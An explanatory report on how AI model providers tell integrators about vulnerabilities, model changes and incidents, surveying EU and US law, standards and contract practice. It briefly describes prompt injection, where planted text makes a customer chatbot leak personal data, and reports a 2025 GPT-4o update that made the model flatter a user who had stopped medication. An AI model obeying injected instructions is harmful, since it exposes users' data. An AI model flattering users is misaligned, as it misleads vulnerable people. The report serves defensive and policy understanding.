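# How AI model providers tell the companies that build on their models about vulnerabilities, model changes and incidents

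## What integrators depend on and what they need to be told

Companies that build products on large AI models usually get those models from someone else. A provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, develops a foundation model (a large model trained for general use, which other companies adapt to particular tasks) and sells access to it over the internet. An integrator builds a product or an internal system on that model. The integrator may get the model through a hosting platform, a cloud service such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Foundry that serves models, often ones developed by other companies. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) gives the example of an integrator called Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers with its own instructions and tools.

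An integrator relies on work that it cannot inspect. If the provider withdraws the model, the integrator's product stops working. If the provider changes the model, the product may start to give different answers. If someone breaks into the provider or the platform, they may take the data of the integrator's customers. The integrator often learns of these events from a notice or, if none comes, from customer complaints. This raises the questions of who must tell whom, what they must tell them and by when, and how anyone outside can check that they did.

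### One request and the parts it passes through

Suppose an online shop runs its support chatbot on one of Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, and a customer asks the chatbot where a parcel is. The shop is the integrator. Its software takes the question, adds a system prompt (standing instructions about the chatbot's purpose and how it should answer), looks up the order in a database and combines all of this into one piece of text. A client library, a package of ready-made code that the shop's developers installed, sends the text to Bedrock, whose servers run the model and send the answer back.

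The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which Anthropic fixed in training, but Anthropic does not run it on Bedrock. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which owns Bedrock, explains in *Data protection* that it copies each provider's software into accounts the provider cannot enter, so the provider does not see the logs or the customers' prompts and answers. This is good for the privacy of the shop's customers, but it also means that Anthropic could not search those logs to find out which Bedrock customers a flaw had affected. AWS or the shop would have to do that.

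Microsoft's guidance on shared responsibility for AI describes two safety systems. The one in the platform screens inputs and outputs for harmful content. The one in the application inspects the material that goes into the prompt, as well as the plugins and data sources the application uses. The integrator is responsible for the application's safety system and may or may not get settings for the platform's.

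The shop also doesn't write every instruction that governs the answer. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the provider's baseline rules rank above the integrator's instructions, which rank above the end user's preferences, and no party can fully see the constraints the others have set.

The choice of model partly determines whether conversations are stored and who can read them. Bedrock customers can choose to have nothing stored, but AWS's *Data retention* lists three models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, that won't run under that setting without a special exemption. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to these models, so AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and its staff may read them. Anthropic does not receive this data. If a shop moved from Claude Opus 4.8, which permits zero retention, to Fable 5.2, AWS would hold up to 30 days of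 its customers' conversations, and the shop would have a new reason to want to hear quickly about any breach at AWS.

Control is divided differently when the integrator buys directly from the provider, and differently again when the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained weights.

| Part | Provider serves the model | Hosting platform serves it | Integrator runs open weights itself |
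|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider develops them, platform holds a copy | Integrator holds a copy and can alter it |
| Serving software | Provider | Platform | Integrator |
| Safety filters | Provider, plus the integrator's own | Platform, plus the integrator's own | Integrator, if it adds any |
| System prompt | Integrator, beneath the provider's rules | Integrator, beneath the provider's rules | Integrator |
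| Client library | Provider publishes, integrator installs | Platform or provider publishes, integrator installs | Integrator chooses and installs |
| Stored prompts and outputs | Provider and integrator | Platform and integrator | Integrator |

When control is split like this, it is hard to determine who is at fault. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an OASIS Open project, describes a case of prompt injection. In this type of attack, text that reaches the model contains the attacker's instructions. Here, the attacker gets a customer-facing chatbot to reveal personal data from a database. CoSAI holds the provider responsible for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform is responsible for keeping its customers' systems separate to contain the damage. The application's developer is responsible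 for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the organisation that deployed the chatbot is responsible for deciding which data it could reach. CoSAI expects each party to blame the next if there is no such allocation.

CoSAI also recommends that providers publish and maintain disclosures about model versions and vulnerabilities, and that platforms notify customers of incidents on the platform. These recommendations are not legal duties, but they are needed because, as *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) notes, each party can generally see and control only the components it manages.

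### Vulnerabilities, model changes and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has. One example is CVE-2026-21852, a flaw in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code that could let an attacker extract data. *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story*, by the security company Expel, lists the remedy as an update to version 2.0.65. The integrator has to find out whether it runs an affected version, then install the fix or limit its exposure until a fix exists.

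A model change is a change in what an integrator gets when it requests a model by name, including when the model is no longer available. For example, OpenAI pointed the name chat-latest at a newer model on 24 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. The integrator has to test its product again and, if the provider is withdrawing the model, move to another one before the withdrawal date.

An incident is an event that has already harmed or exposed systems, data or people, such as the breach at Fireworks AI, which serves models to other businesses. After a breach, the integrator has to work out which of its data and access keys the intruder could reach, replace those keys, and decide which of its customers and regulators to inform.

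The categories overlap. A vulnerability leads to an incident once someone uses it to do harm, and a provider that repairs a hosted model also changes it. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It kept the models' names the same and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations, the test cases they use to score a model on their own tasks. An integrator that had adjusted its prompts to work around the bug may have had to change them back.

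Vulnerability disclosure has an established vocabulary. A researcher who finds a vulnerability commonly reports it to the supplier in private, and both keep it private for an agreed time while the supplier works on a fix. This is called coordinated disclosure. It normally ends with an advisory, a published notice that describes the vulnerability, whom it affects and what they should do. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an identifier in a public catalogue that lets people be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Authorised organisations, many of them suppliers of the affected products, assign these identifiers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), these organisations should disclose a vulnerability and give it a CVE if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess a risk. They may not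 base this decision solely on the fact that the product is AI or runs in the cloud.

The terms for model changes are less settled. A snapshot is a version of a model that the provider says will not change, often with a date in its name. An alias is a name that the provider can later point to a different snapshot. An integrator cannot always tell from the name which one it is. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation. OpenAI calls chat-latest a snapshot, although it regularly points the name to a new model, and it recommends other models for production use.

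Deprecation is a provider's announcement that it will withdraw a model on a stated date. Retirement (OpenAI calls it "shut down") is the withdrawal itself, after which requests to the model fail or go to a replacement. For example, OpenAI announced on 11 June 2026 that it would shut down the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 on 11 December. OpenAI promises in *Deprecations* to notify affected customers by email and in its documentation, with a notice period that depends on the kind of model.

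### How this differs from ordinary software

A company that uses an ordinary software library decides when to update it. Many libraries also follow semantic versioning, a convention in which developers raise the first part of the version number to warn that an update may break existing code. OpenAI's *API Overview* says the company's client libraries follow this convention. But the provider can change the model those libraries connect to without the integrator installing anything.

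Pinning, or requesting a snapshot by name, removes much of this exposure but probably not all of it. Anthropic promises to keep the weights behind a model ID fixed, but not the software around them, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (which picks each next piece of text from the options the model has scored). It tells customers that if a stable ID starts to behave differently, an update to that software is the most likely cause. *Foundation Model Versioning*, guidance from FINOS, a foundation for open-source work in finance, adds that a provider might also, without telling anyone, change a hidden system prompt, the hardware, the default settings or the numerical precision at which the model runs.

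Updates are frequent, and few are about safety. The Future Society, a nonprofit, examined 143 changelog updates from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI from October 2023 to January 2025. It reports in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* that 61.1% of them could increase systemic risk, for example through new features, greater capability or wider deployment, and that 4.8% concentrated on safety and security. The first category is broad. The study counts only the updates that providers chose to log, and it does not measure how many broke a downstream product.

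Even an integrator that watches closely may miss a change, because the same model can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. If a change lowers a model's success rate on a task from 95% to 90%, its failure rate doubles. An integrator that runs 20 tests should expect one failure before the change and two after it. But the unchanged model would fail two or more times in about a quarter of such runs, so two failures are weak evidence of a change. OpenAI sensibly advises customers to pin versions and run evaluations, but detecting a shift of this size takes many test cases. With a notice from the provider, the integrator would know when to look.

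Some flaws, such as prompt injection, have no known complete fix. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, a visitor slips database commands into a form. Web developers can stop it by using queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text, with no such barrier between them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that prompt injection will remain "a residual risk" that no product can fully remove. The Record, a security news site, also quotes the agency as saying there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate it.

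According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), retraining on a narrow set of examples does not reliably fix flaws in learned behaviour either, and sometimes only hides the vulnerability better. Only retraining the model from scratch gives certainty, and few providers would pay for that each time a flaw is discovered. So besides any version number to install, an advisory about such a flaw needs to describe the behaviour well enough for the integrator to decide which data and tools to keep out of the model's reach.

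Not every AI vulnerability fits this description. The CVE Program's AI working group told the CVE Board (2025) that the problem usually lies in software that uses a model, not in the model. The Claude Code flaw was in an application, and an ordinary update fixed it.

Unlike a hosted model, an integrator's copy of an open-weight model does not change unless the integrator changes it, and the provider cannot withdraw it. But the provider also cannot patch it, and has no complete list of who holds a copy, since anyone who has the files can pass them on. *Can Open Be Too Open?* points out that people can run these models offline and so may never hear of an update. More parties also come between the provider and the product. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the site dri.es, distinguishes the organisation that releases the model, the repository that distributes it, the team that fine-tunes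 it (trains it further for a particular purpose) and the company that builds it into a product. A warning from the provider may have to pass through the repository and the fine-tuning team to reach that company. An integrator can avoid some of these problems by paying a host to run the model. Alibaba, for example, hosts its own open-weight models on its cloud service. The host then has a list of customers to warn, but it can also change the model they are using.

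## What the law requires providers to tell their customers

No single law in the European Union or the United States requires a provider to tell all its integrators about vulnerabilities, model changes and incidents. Integrators have partial rights under laws meant mainly to govern AI safety, product security, personal data and banks. For example, the online shop whose support chatbot runs on a Claude model through Amazon Bedrock might have customers in the EU. If an intruder copied those customers' conversations from AWS's servers, data protection law would require AWS to tell the shop. But probably no law would require anyone to tell the shop about a change to the serving software that made the chatbot worse at reading order numbers.

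### Documentation under the EU AI Act

In the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), a foundation model is a "general-purpose AI model" and an integrator that builds an AI system on one is a "downstream provider". The Act's broadest duty towards integrators is in Article 53(1)(b), which requires a provider to draw up, keep up to date and make available documentation for companies that intend to build on its model (European Commission, *Article 53*, web page with the text as it stood on 27 July 2026). The documentation must give integrators a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. Providers may still protect their trade secrets.

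The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that model providers must give the companies that build on their models. It includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, the tools needed for integration and some information about the training data. The list does not include vulnerabilities, incidents, or planned changes or retirements.

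An integrator could argue that a known vulnerability is one of the "limitations" it has a right to understand. That seems plausible for a lasting weakness, such as a model's unusual susceptibility to prompt injection, but the argument is hard to apply to temporary problems. The image-understanding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and OpenAI's repair of it, changed none of the information listed in Annex XII. Even when the documentation does change, Article 53 only obliges the provider to make the new version available, not to alert anyone.

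The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to demonstrate compliance, adds some detail. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* is an unofficial copy of the relevant part. Signatories can record the required information in a standard form that marks which items are for integrators and which are for authorities. They commit to updating the documentation when the facts change, including for updated versions of the same model, and to keeping old versions of the documentation for 10 years after the model goes on the market. They also publish contact details for requests. If an integrator needs further information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the signatory must supply it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances.

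An integrator has to suspect that something has changed before it can use this right. The signatory promises only to provide the most current documentation, so an integrator that wants to compare versions would need to save its own copies.

Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, as the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* notes. A provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying.

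Many open-weight models fall outside Article 53(1)(b), because providers are exempt if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations is in this category. An integrator that builds on a smaller open-weight model may therefore have no right to this documentation.

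The European Commission's AI Office has had powers to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for intentional or negligent breaches at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the most advanced models, the Commission says it can also demand information, require measures to reduce risk and have a model withdrawn. But it calls compliance talks with providers its "first tool of choice" and plans to use its formal powers when talks are not enough.

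SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2026 as the start of enforcement for new models and 2027 for those on the market before 2 August 2025. OpenAI's snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07 came five days too late to qualify for the 2027 date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, gave makers of high-risk systems extra time, but the law firm Steptoe points out that it did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

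An integrator that thinks a provider has broken these rules can complain to the European Commission, whose *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the procedure. The integrator fills in a form, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider, and gives reasons for the complaint, with supporting documents if possible. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. Some integrators may hesitate to identify themselves in a complaint about a company whose model they cannot easily replace.

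### Written agreements for high-risk AI systems

Integrators that build high-risk AI systems will get a stronger right. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications, are those that must meet the Act's strictest product requirements. Under Article 25(4), the integrator and the supplier of a model inside the system will have to agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will provide. The agreement must cover enough for the integrator to comply fully with the Act.

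The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, changed this rule in three ways. It added "AI model" to the list of supplies that Article 25(4) covers, which makes it harder for a provider to argue that the rule does not apply to it. It made breaches of Article 25(2) and 25(4) punishable under Article 99(4) by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*. It also postponed Article 25(4), which will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

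The Act leaves the contents of the agreement open. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests what suppliers might share, including events that may make performance deteriorate, possible vulnerabilities, patches when they become available, and serious incidents in other companies' systems that use the same model. The paper was written for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Microsoft and Apple. Schnurr recommends that agreements provide for both "push", where the supplier sends information unprompted, and "pull", where the customer asks for it. Push suits model updates, because the customer may not know there is an update to ask about.

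It is also unclear who has to sign the agreement that Article 25(4) requires. On its face, the article calls for one between the maker of the high-risk system and each of its suppliers. But a recruitment company that uses a Claude model through Bedrock has a contract with AWS for the service, and a company that buys a finished chatbot system may not know which model is inside. Schnurr proposes passing information along the chain of existing contracts, with each supplier collecting what it needs from its own suppliers. The Act mostly doesn't cover the contracts between suppliers and their own suppliers, and Schnurr wants the Commission to issue guidance on them.

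Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would exempt a supplier whose terms rule out high-risk uses. The exemption would protect a supplier that never expected its model to screen job applicants, but it would also give every provider an easy way to avoid the duty. To prevent that, Schnurr would disregard the exclusion if the supplier knew of the high-risk use and had accepted it, for example by marketing its model for that purpose.

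The European Commission's *Article 25* contains one explicit duty to disclose weaknesses. If a company repurposes an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk, the original maker must tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" where these matter for compliance. The duty applies to makers of AI systems, but it does not apply if the original maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

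### Serious incidents go to the authorities

Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives signatories two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission has published a template for these reports, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The maximum fine is the same as for Article 53.

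Article 55 does not require the provider to send the report, or a summary of it, to integrators. But under Article 73, an integrator with a high-risk system must itself report serious incidents to a national authority and then investigate them, and it may need the provider's help to find the cause. Schnurr observes that Article 73 does not oblige suppliers to cooperate in the investigation, so the integrator has to rely on whatever help it secured under Article 25(4).

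### Exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) comes closer to a general duty to warn customers. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required a manufacturer to report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting. The report goes to a national computer security incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. It must report severe security incidents on the same schedule, except that the final report is due a month after the 72-hour notification.

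Article 14(8) also requires the manufacturer to inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the exploited vulnerability or severe incident and any measures users can take. The article sets no fixed deadline, but if the manufacturer does not inform users in a timely manner, the response team may do so itself. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

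These duties begin only when there is reliable evidence of exploitation, so a vulnerability that a researcher has reported privately and nobody has yet exploited does not trigger them. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers will also have to publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed, although in justified cases they may delay this until users have had a chance to install the update.

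From the same date, Article 13(6) will also require a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product to tell the company or person that makes or maintains the component. An integrator that sells an app would have to tell a provider about a flaw it discovers in the provider's client library. The provider would not have to pass that report on at once to the other integrators that use the library.

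The Cyber Resilience Act may cover a hosted model. Its definition of a product includes "remote data processing" if the manufacturer designed the remote software, or had it designed under its responsibility, and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. Claude Code, which developers install on their own computers, seems to meet this test. Anthropic designed both the tool and the model it uses, and the tool does not work without the model. If attackers exploited a flaw in either one, Anthropic would probably have to tell affected users.

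The case is weaker for an integrator that only sends requests to a provider's servers. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude cloud services that a product's manufacturer was not responsible for designing. The integrator's app is a product, but the model is not part of it, because the integrator did not design the model and is not responsible for it. The provider sells a service, so it has arguably placed no product on the market.

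However, one could argue that the provider's client library is a product, and that the hosted model is the remote processing the library needs to work. Many of these libraries are free, but under the recitals, free software counts as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from other services. This reading fits the wording reasonably well, but oddly, a provider could then avoid the duty by withdrawing its library and letting customers write their own. Until a regulator or court settles the point, an integrator would be unwise to rely on this reading.

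The recitals point to another law for cloud services, the NIS 2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555). Cloud companies within its scope must warn the authorities of a significant incident within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72 hours. Where appropriate, they must also tell customers without undue delay about significant incidents likely to disrupt the service, and tell customers who may be affected by a significant cyber threat what they can do about it. Amazon Bedrock is clearly a cloud service. A provider that sells only its own model over the internet probably offers one too, since the directive's recitals include software delivered as a service. National laws set the fines, and the maximum for the most important companies must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

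### Breaches of personal data, and suppliers to banks

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives integrators a clearer right, but only for breaches of personal data. Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. The shop is normally the controller of its customers' conversations, and AWS is its processor. Article 33(2) requires a processor to notify the controller of a breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. Article 33(1) requires the controller to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them as well. Either company can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

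The processor has no fixed deadline in hours for notifying the controller. In its guidelines on breach notification (2023), the European Data Protection Board treats the controller as aware of a breach once the processor has informed it, so the controller's 72 hours normally start only then. If AWS took ten days to investigate before it told the shop, the shop would still have three days to tell the authority, but its customers' data would have been exposed for much longer. The Board recommends that processors notify promptly and send further details as they find them. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the controller's deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report only for high-risk breaches.

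A processor often relies on other processors. Article 28(4) requires it to impose the same data protection obligations on them by contract, so each company should report a breach to the one that hired it. The Article does not cover changes in a model's behavior, or a stolen access key that exposes no personal data.

Banks, insurers and other financial firms can demand more. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554) has applied since January 2025 and governs their use of outside technology services, which would include a hosted model. Under Article 30, every contract must oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects its service, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also set notice periods and require the supplier to report any development that might materially affect its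 ability to deliver the service as agreed. The firm must also have an exit plan, with a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

This duty is useful to a bank whose fraud checks depend on a model. The provider would plainly have to tell the bank if it was retiring the model. It is less certain that the provider would have to report a quiet change in the model's answers, because the duty depends on agreed service levels, and a contract that sets levels only for uptime and speed would not cover worse answers. The bank therefore has to define answer quality in the contract.

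The financial firm, not the supplier, reports major incidents to its regulator. The firm must send its first report within four hours of classifying the incident as major and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. Under DORA, national authorities can penalise the firm for breaking the rules but cannot fine an ordinary supplier. Suppliers that the EU's financial supervisors have designated as critical do face direct oversight, with daily penalty payments of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover.

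### United States

American state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, require developers to report incidents to the state. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes catastrophic harm, as well as loss of control over a model or theft of model weights that causes death or injury. A breach that only exposed integrators' prompts would not qualify. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

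SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report gives integrators some information, including the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. No comparable requirement applies to smaller changes.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, incident reports also go to the state. An integrator in any of these states could learn of a serious incident from the newspapers after the authorities had received a report.

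State breach laws, which are much older, do protect the provider's customers. They commonly distinguish the business that owns personal data from a vendor that stores it. California and New York require the vendor to notify the owner "immediately following discovery" of a breach, while Florida allows up to 10 days. The owner must then notify the people affected and often a state authority. Penalties vary by state, and in California injured customers can sue for damages.

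These laws apply only to specified kinds of information, such as a name together with a social security or bank account number. A support conversation about a late parcel might contain none of these. A provider might therefore have no statutory duty to tell an American shop about a breach that it would have to report to a European one.

### Technical standards that cover changed behaviour

The most specific official text on model changes is voluntary. In January 2025 the UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which the European standards body ETSI later turned into an international standard, ETSI EN 304 223. Both set out 13 principles for "developers", who create or adapt a model or system, and "system operators", who put it to use. A provider is a developer, and an integrator is usually a system operator but may also be a developer.

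The principle on updates requires developers to provide security updates where possible and notify operators of them. If a developer cannot provide an update, it must have another plan to reduce the risk, which is relevant to flaws such as prompt injection. Developers should also treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again.

Under the standard, developers should help operators evaluate and respond to model changes, for example through preview access before release or versioned interfaces, which let a customer stay on the old version while it tests the new one. The word "should" makes this a recommendation, whereas developers "shall" notify operators of security updates, which is a condition of meeting the standard. A provider could therefore conform without giving its customers any preview.

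There is no penalty for ignoring either document, but an integrator can still ask a provider whether it conforms or write the standard into the contract.

### The debate over a general duty

Supporters of a general duty to notify integrators can argue that the provider is often the only one that knows about a change or flaw, and that a right to request information does little for an integrator with no reason to ask. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* describes a hypothetical healthcare startup whose mental health assistant begins to echo patients' wishes instead of clinical guidance after a seemingly routine update. It compares this with OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model so eager to please that it congratulated a user who had reported stopping their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update. The article recommends standard public documentation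 for all model changes. The GPT-4o case makes the danger credible, but it involved ChatGPT's own users and does not show how often such updates harm integrators.

There is also a fairness argument for disclosure. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, treat the output of a customised model as the joint work of the provider and the customer. They argue that the provider should generally not be liable for risks that arise only from the customer's use, with narrow exceptions such as a failure to warn of known limitations. If integrators are to carry most of the risk of their own applications, they need to know what the provider knows. An opponent of new legislation could use the same argument, since liability for failing to warn already gives providers a reason to disclose. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because an integrator would first have to suffer harm and then show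 that the provider had known about the limitation.

Cost is the most obvious objection. Schnurr notes that a supplier that has to send information unprompted must maintain a channel to every relevant customer. Schnurr also fears that broad requests would flood suppliers and delay their answers to legitimate ones, and that some suppliers would stop serving high-risk fields such as medicine. These worries apply more to individual requests than to announcements, which cost little more to send to 10,000 customers than to ten. OpenAI, for example, already promises to email customers about model retirements.

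A notification law need not overwhelm integrators with notices. The changelogs that the Future Society studied averaged fewer than two updates a month per company. A duty that also covered every adjustment to request routers and safety classifiers would produce many more notices, and integrators might stop reading them. The Future Society proposes simplifying or waiving risk assessments for minor updates, and a notification law could make a similar exception.

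But a provider that notifies customers only of changes it considers important will miss some that matter to them. It cannot know, for example, that a small change in how its model writes dates will break one customer's order lookup. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) similarly argues that the original developers of foundation models are unlikely to predict the risks of every modification other companies make. A public, dated log of all changes, with direct messages for the largest, would reduce this problem without sending customers a message about every change.

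The security objection is stronger. A warning to thousands of integrators about an unfixed vulnerability would almost certainly reach attackers. Schnurr suggests sharing such information through agreed channels and giving the most sensitive information to an authority or a trusted third party instead of the customer. Neither would help an integrator that needs to switch off a vulnerable feature that day. However, the objection hardly applies to ordinary model changes, and it is weak for a breach that the attacker already knows about.

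Schnurr also worries that extending the rules for high-risk systems to everyone would undermine the AI Act's principle that duties should match the risk. Yet Schnurr expects serious incidents outside the high-risk fields too, and suggests that industry could build a shared incident database, as aviation has done. Williams and colleagues conclude that relying on voluntary guidance and clearer liability rules would keep regulation narrow but might not be enough. They expect some regulation of the original developers to be necessary.

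The case for a legal duty looks strongest where notice is easy to give and of little use to attackers, as when a model changes but keeps its name or a breach exposes an integrator's data. For unfixed vulnerabilities, a blanket duty could do more harm than good. A more promising approach is that of the Cyber Resilience Act, where the duty to warn users starts once exploitation is known.

### Duties to customers and duties to authorities

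For the fines below, where the law gives both a sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, the maximum is the higher of the two.

| Rule | Duty to customers | Duty to authorities | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Provider keeps documentation current and available; Code signatories answer requests within 14 days | Provider supplies technical documentation on request | €15 million or 3% |
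| AI Act, Article 25(4), from December 2027 or August 2028 | Supplier agrees in writing what it will tell the maker of a high-risk system | None | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 55 | None | Provider reports serious incidents without undue delay; Code signatories within 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturer informs affected users of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents; no fixed deadline | Manufacturer warns within 24 hours, notifies within 72 hours, then sends a final report | €15 million or 2.5% |
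| NIS 2 Directive | Cloud company tells customers of significant incidents without undue delay, where appropriate | Cloud company warns within 24 hours and notifies within 72 hours | National law; ceiling of at least €10 million or 2% for the most important companies |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Processor tells controller of a personal data breach without undue delay | Controller reports within 72 hours where feasible | €10 million or 2% |
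| DORA | Supplier gives the notice its contract with the financial firm requires | Financial firm reports major incidents within 4 hours of classification and 24 hours of awareness | National law; daily payments for critical suppliers |
| California SB 53 | No direct notice; public report on new or substantially modified models | Developer reports critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation |
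| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | No direct notice of incidents | Developer reports safety incidents to the state, within 72 hours in New York | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million |
| State breach laws | Vendor tells the data's owner, immediately in California and New York, within 10 days in Florida | Data's owner reports to the state in many cases | Varies by state |
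| ETSI EN 304 223 and UK code | Developer notifies operators of security updates and should help them evaluate model changes | None | None (voluntary) |

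## Checking a provider's record and writing notice into the contract

The law leaves providers and integrators to agree on notice of most model changes and unexploited vulnerabilities. An integrator that wants notice has to choose a provider that already gives it, get a written promise, or preferably do both. It should do this before signing, because once its prompts and tests are tailored to one model, switching is expensive and the provider has less reason to negotiate.

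### Reading a provider's public record

A buyer can start with the provider's changelog. A useful entry gives a date, the exact model names, what changed and what customers should do. OpenAI's notice about the image bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna is a good example. To find changes that the log leaves out, the buyer can search developer forums for complaints about a model and check whether the log has an entry for the same week. Complaints are weak evidence on their own, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed.

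The deprecation history is easier to check. For each model the provider has withdrawn, the buyer can count the days between the announcement and the shutdown and compare that with the promised notice period. For gpt-5-2025-08-07, OpenAI gave 183 days' notice. The shortest interval matters more than the average, because one sudden withdrawal can break a product.

Security bulletins are harder to interpret. A provider with 20 advisories may have worse software than a provider with none, or it may disclose vulnerabilities that the other fixes without announcing them. It helps to check whether the advisories cover only software that customers install, such as Claude Code, or the hosted service as well.

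Providers also publish lists of subprocessors, the companies they use to handle customers' personal data. OpenAI (2025) promises in its data processing addendum to announce changes to its list by blog post, in the service or by "other reasonable means", but emails only customers who subscribe. A provider's other suppliers can also expose data. In November 2025 an attacker exported data about some developers from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used for web analytics on the site where developers manage their accounts. The data did not include the developers' prompts or access keys.

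A buyer can compare companies using the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual academic scorecard. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Of the indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the evidence for the other six, including Anthropic, with some help from an AI agent.

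Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. The overall average was 58 in 2024, but part of the fall may come from a stricter test, because the team added indicators and made several harder to satisfy.

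Only a few of the indicators bear directly on notice. They ask whether the company discloses:

- a protocol for versioning and deprecation
- a changelog
- the quantization (reduced numerical precision) of the model it serves through its main channels
- a process for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- major security incidents involving the model

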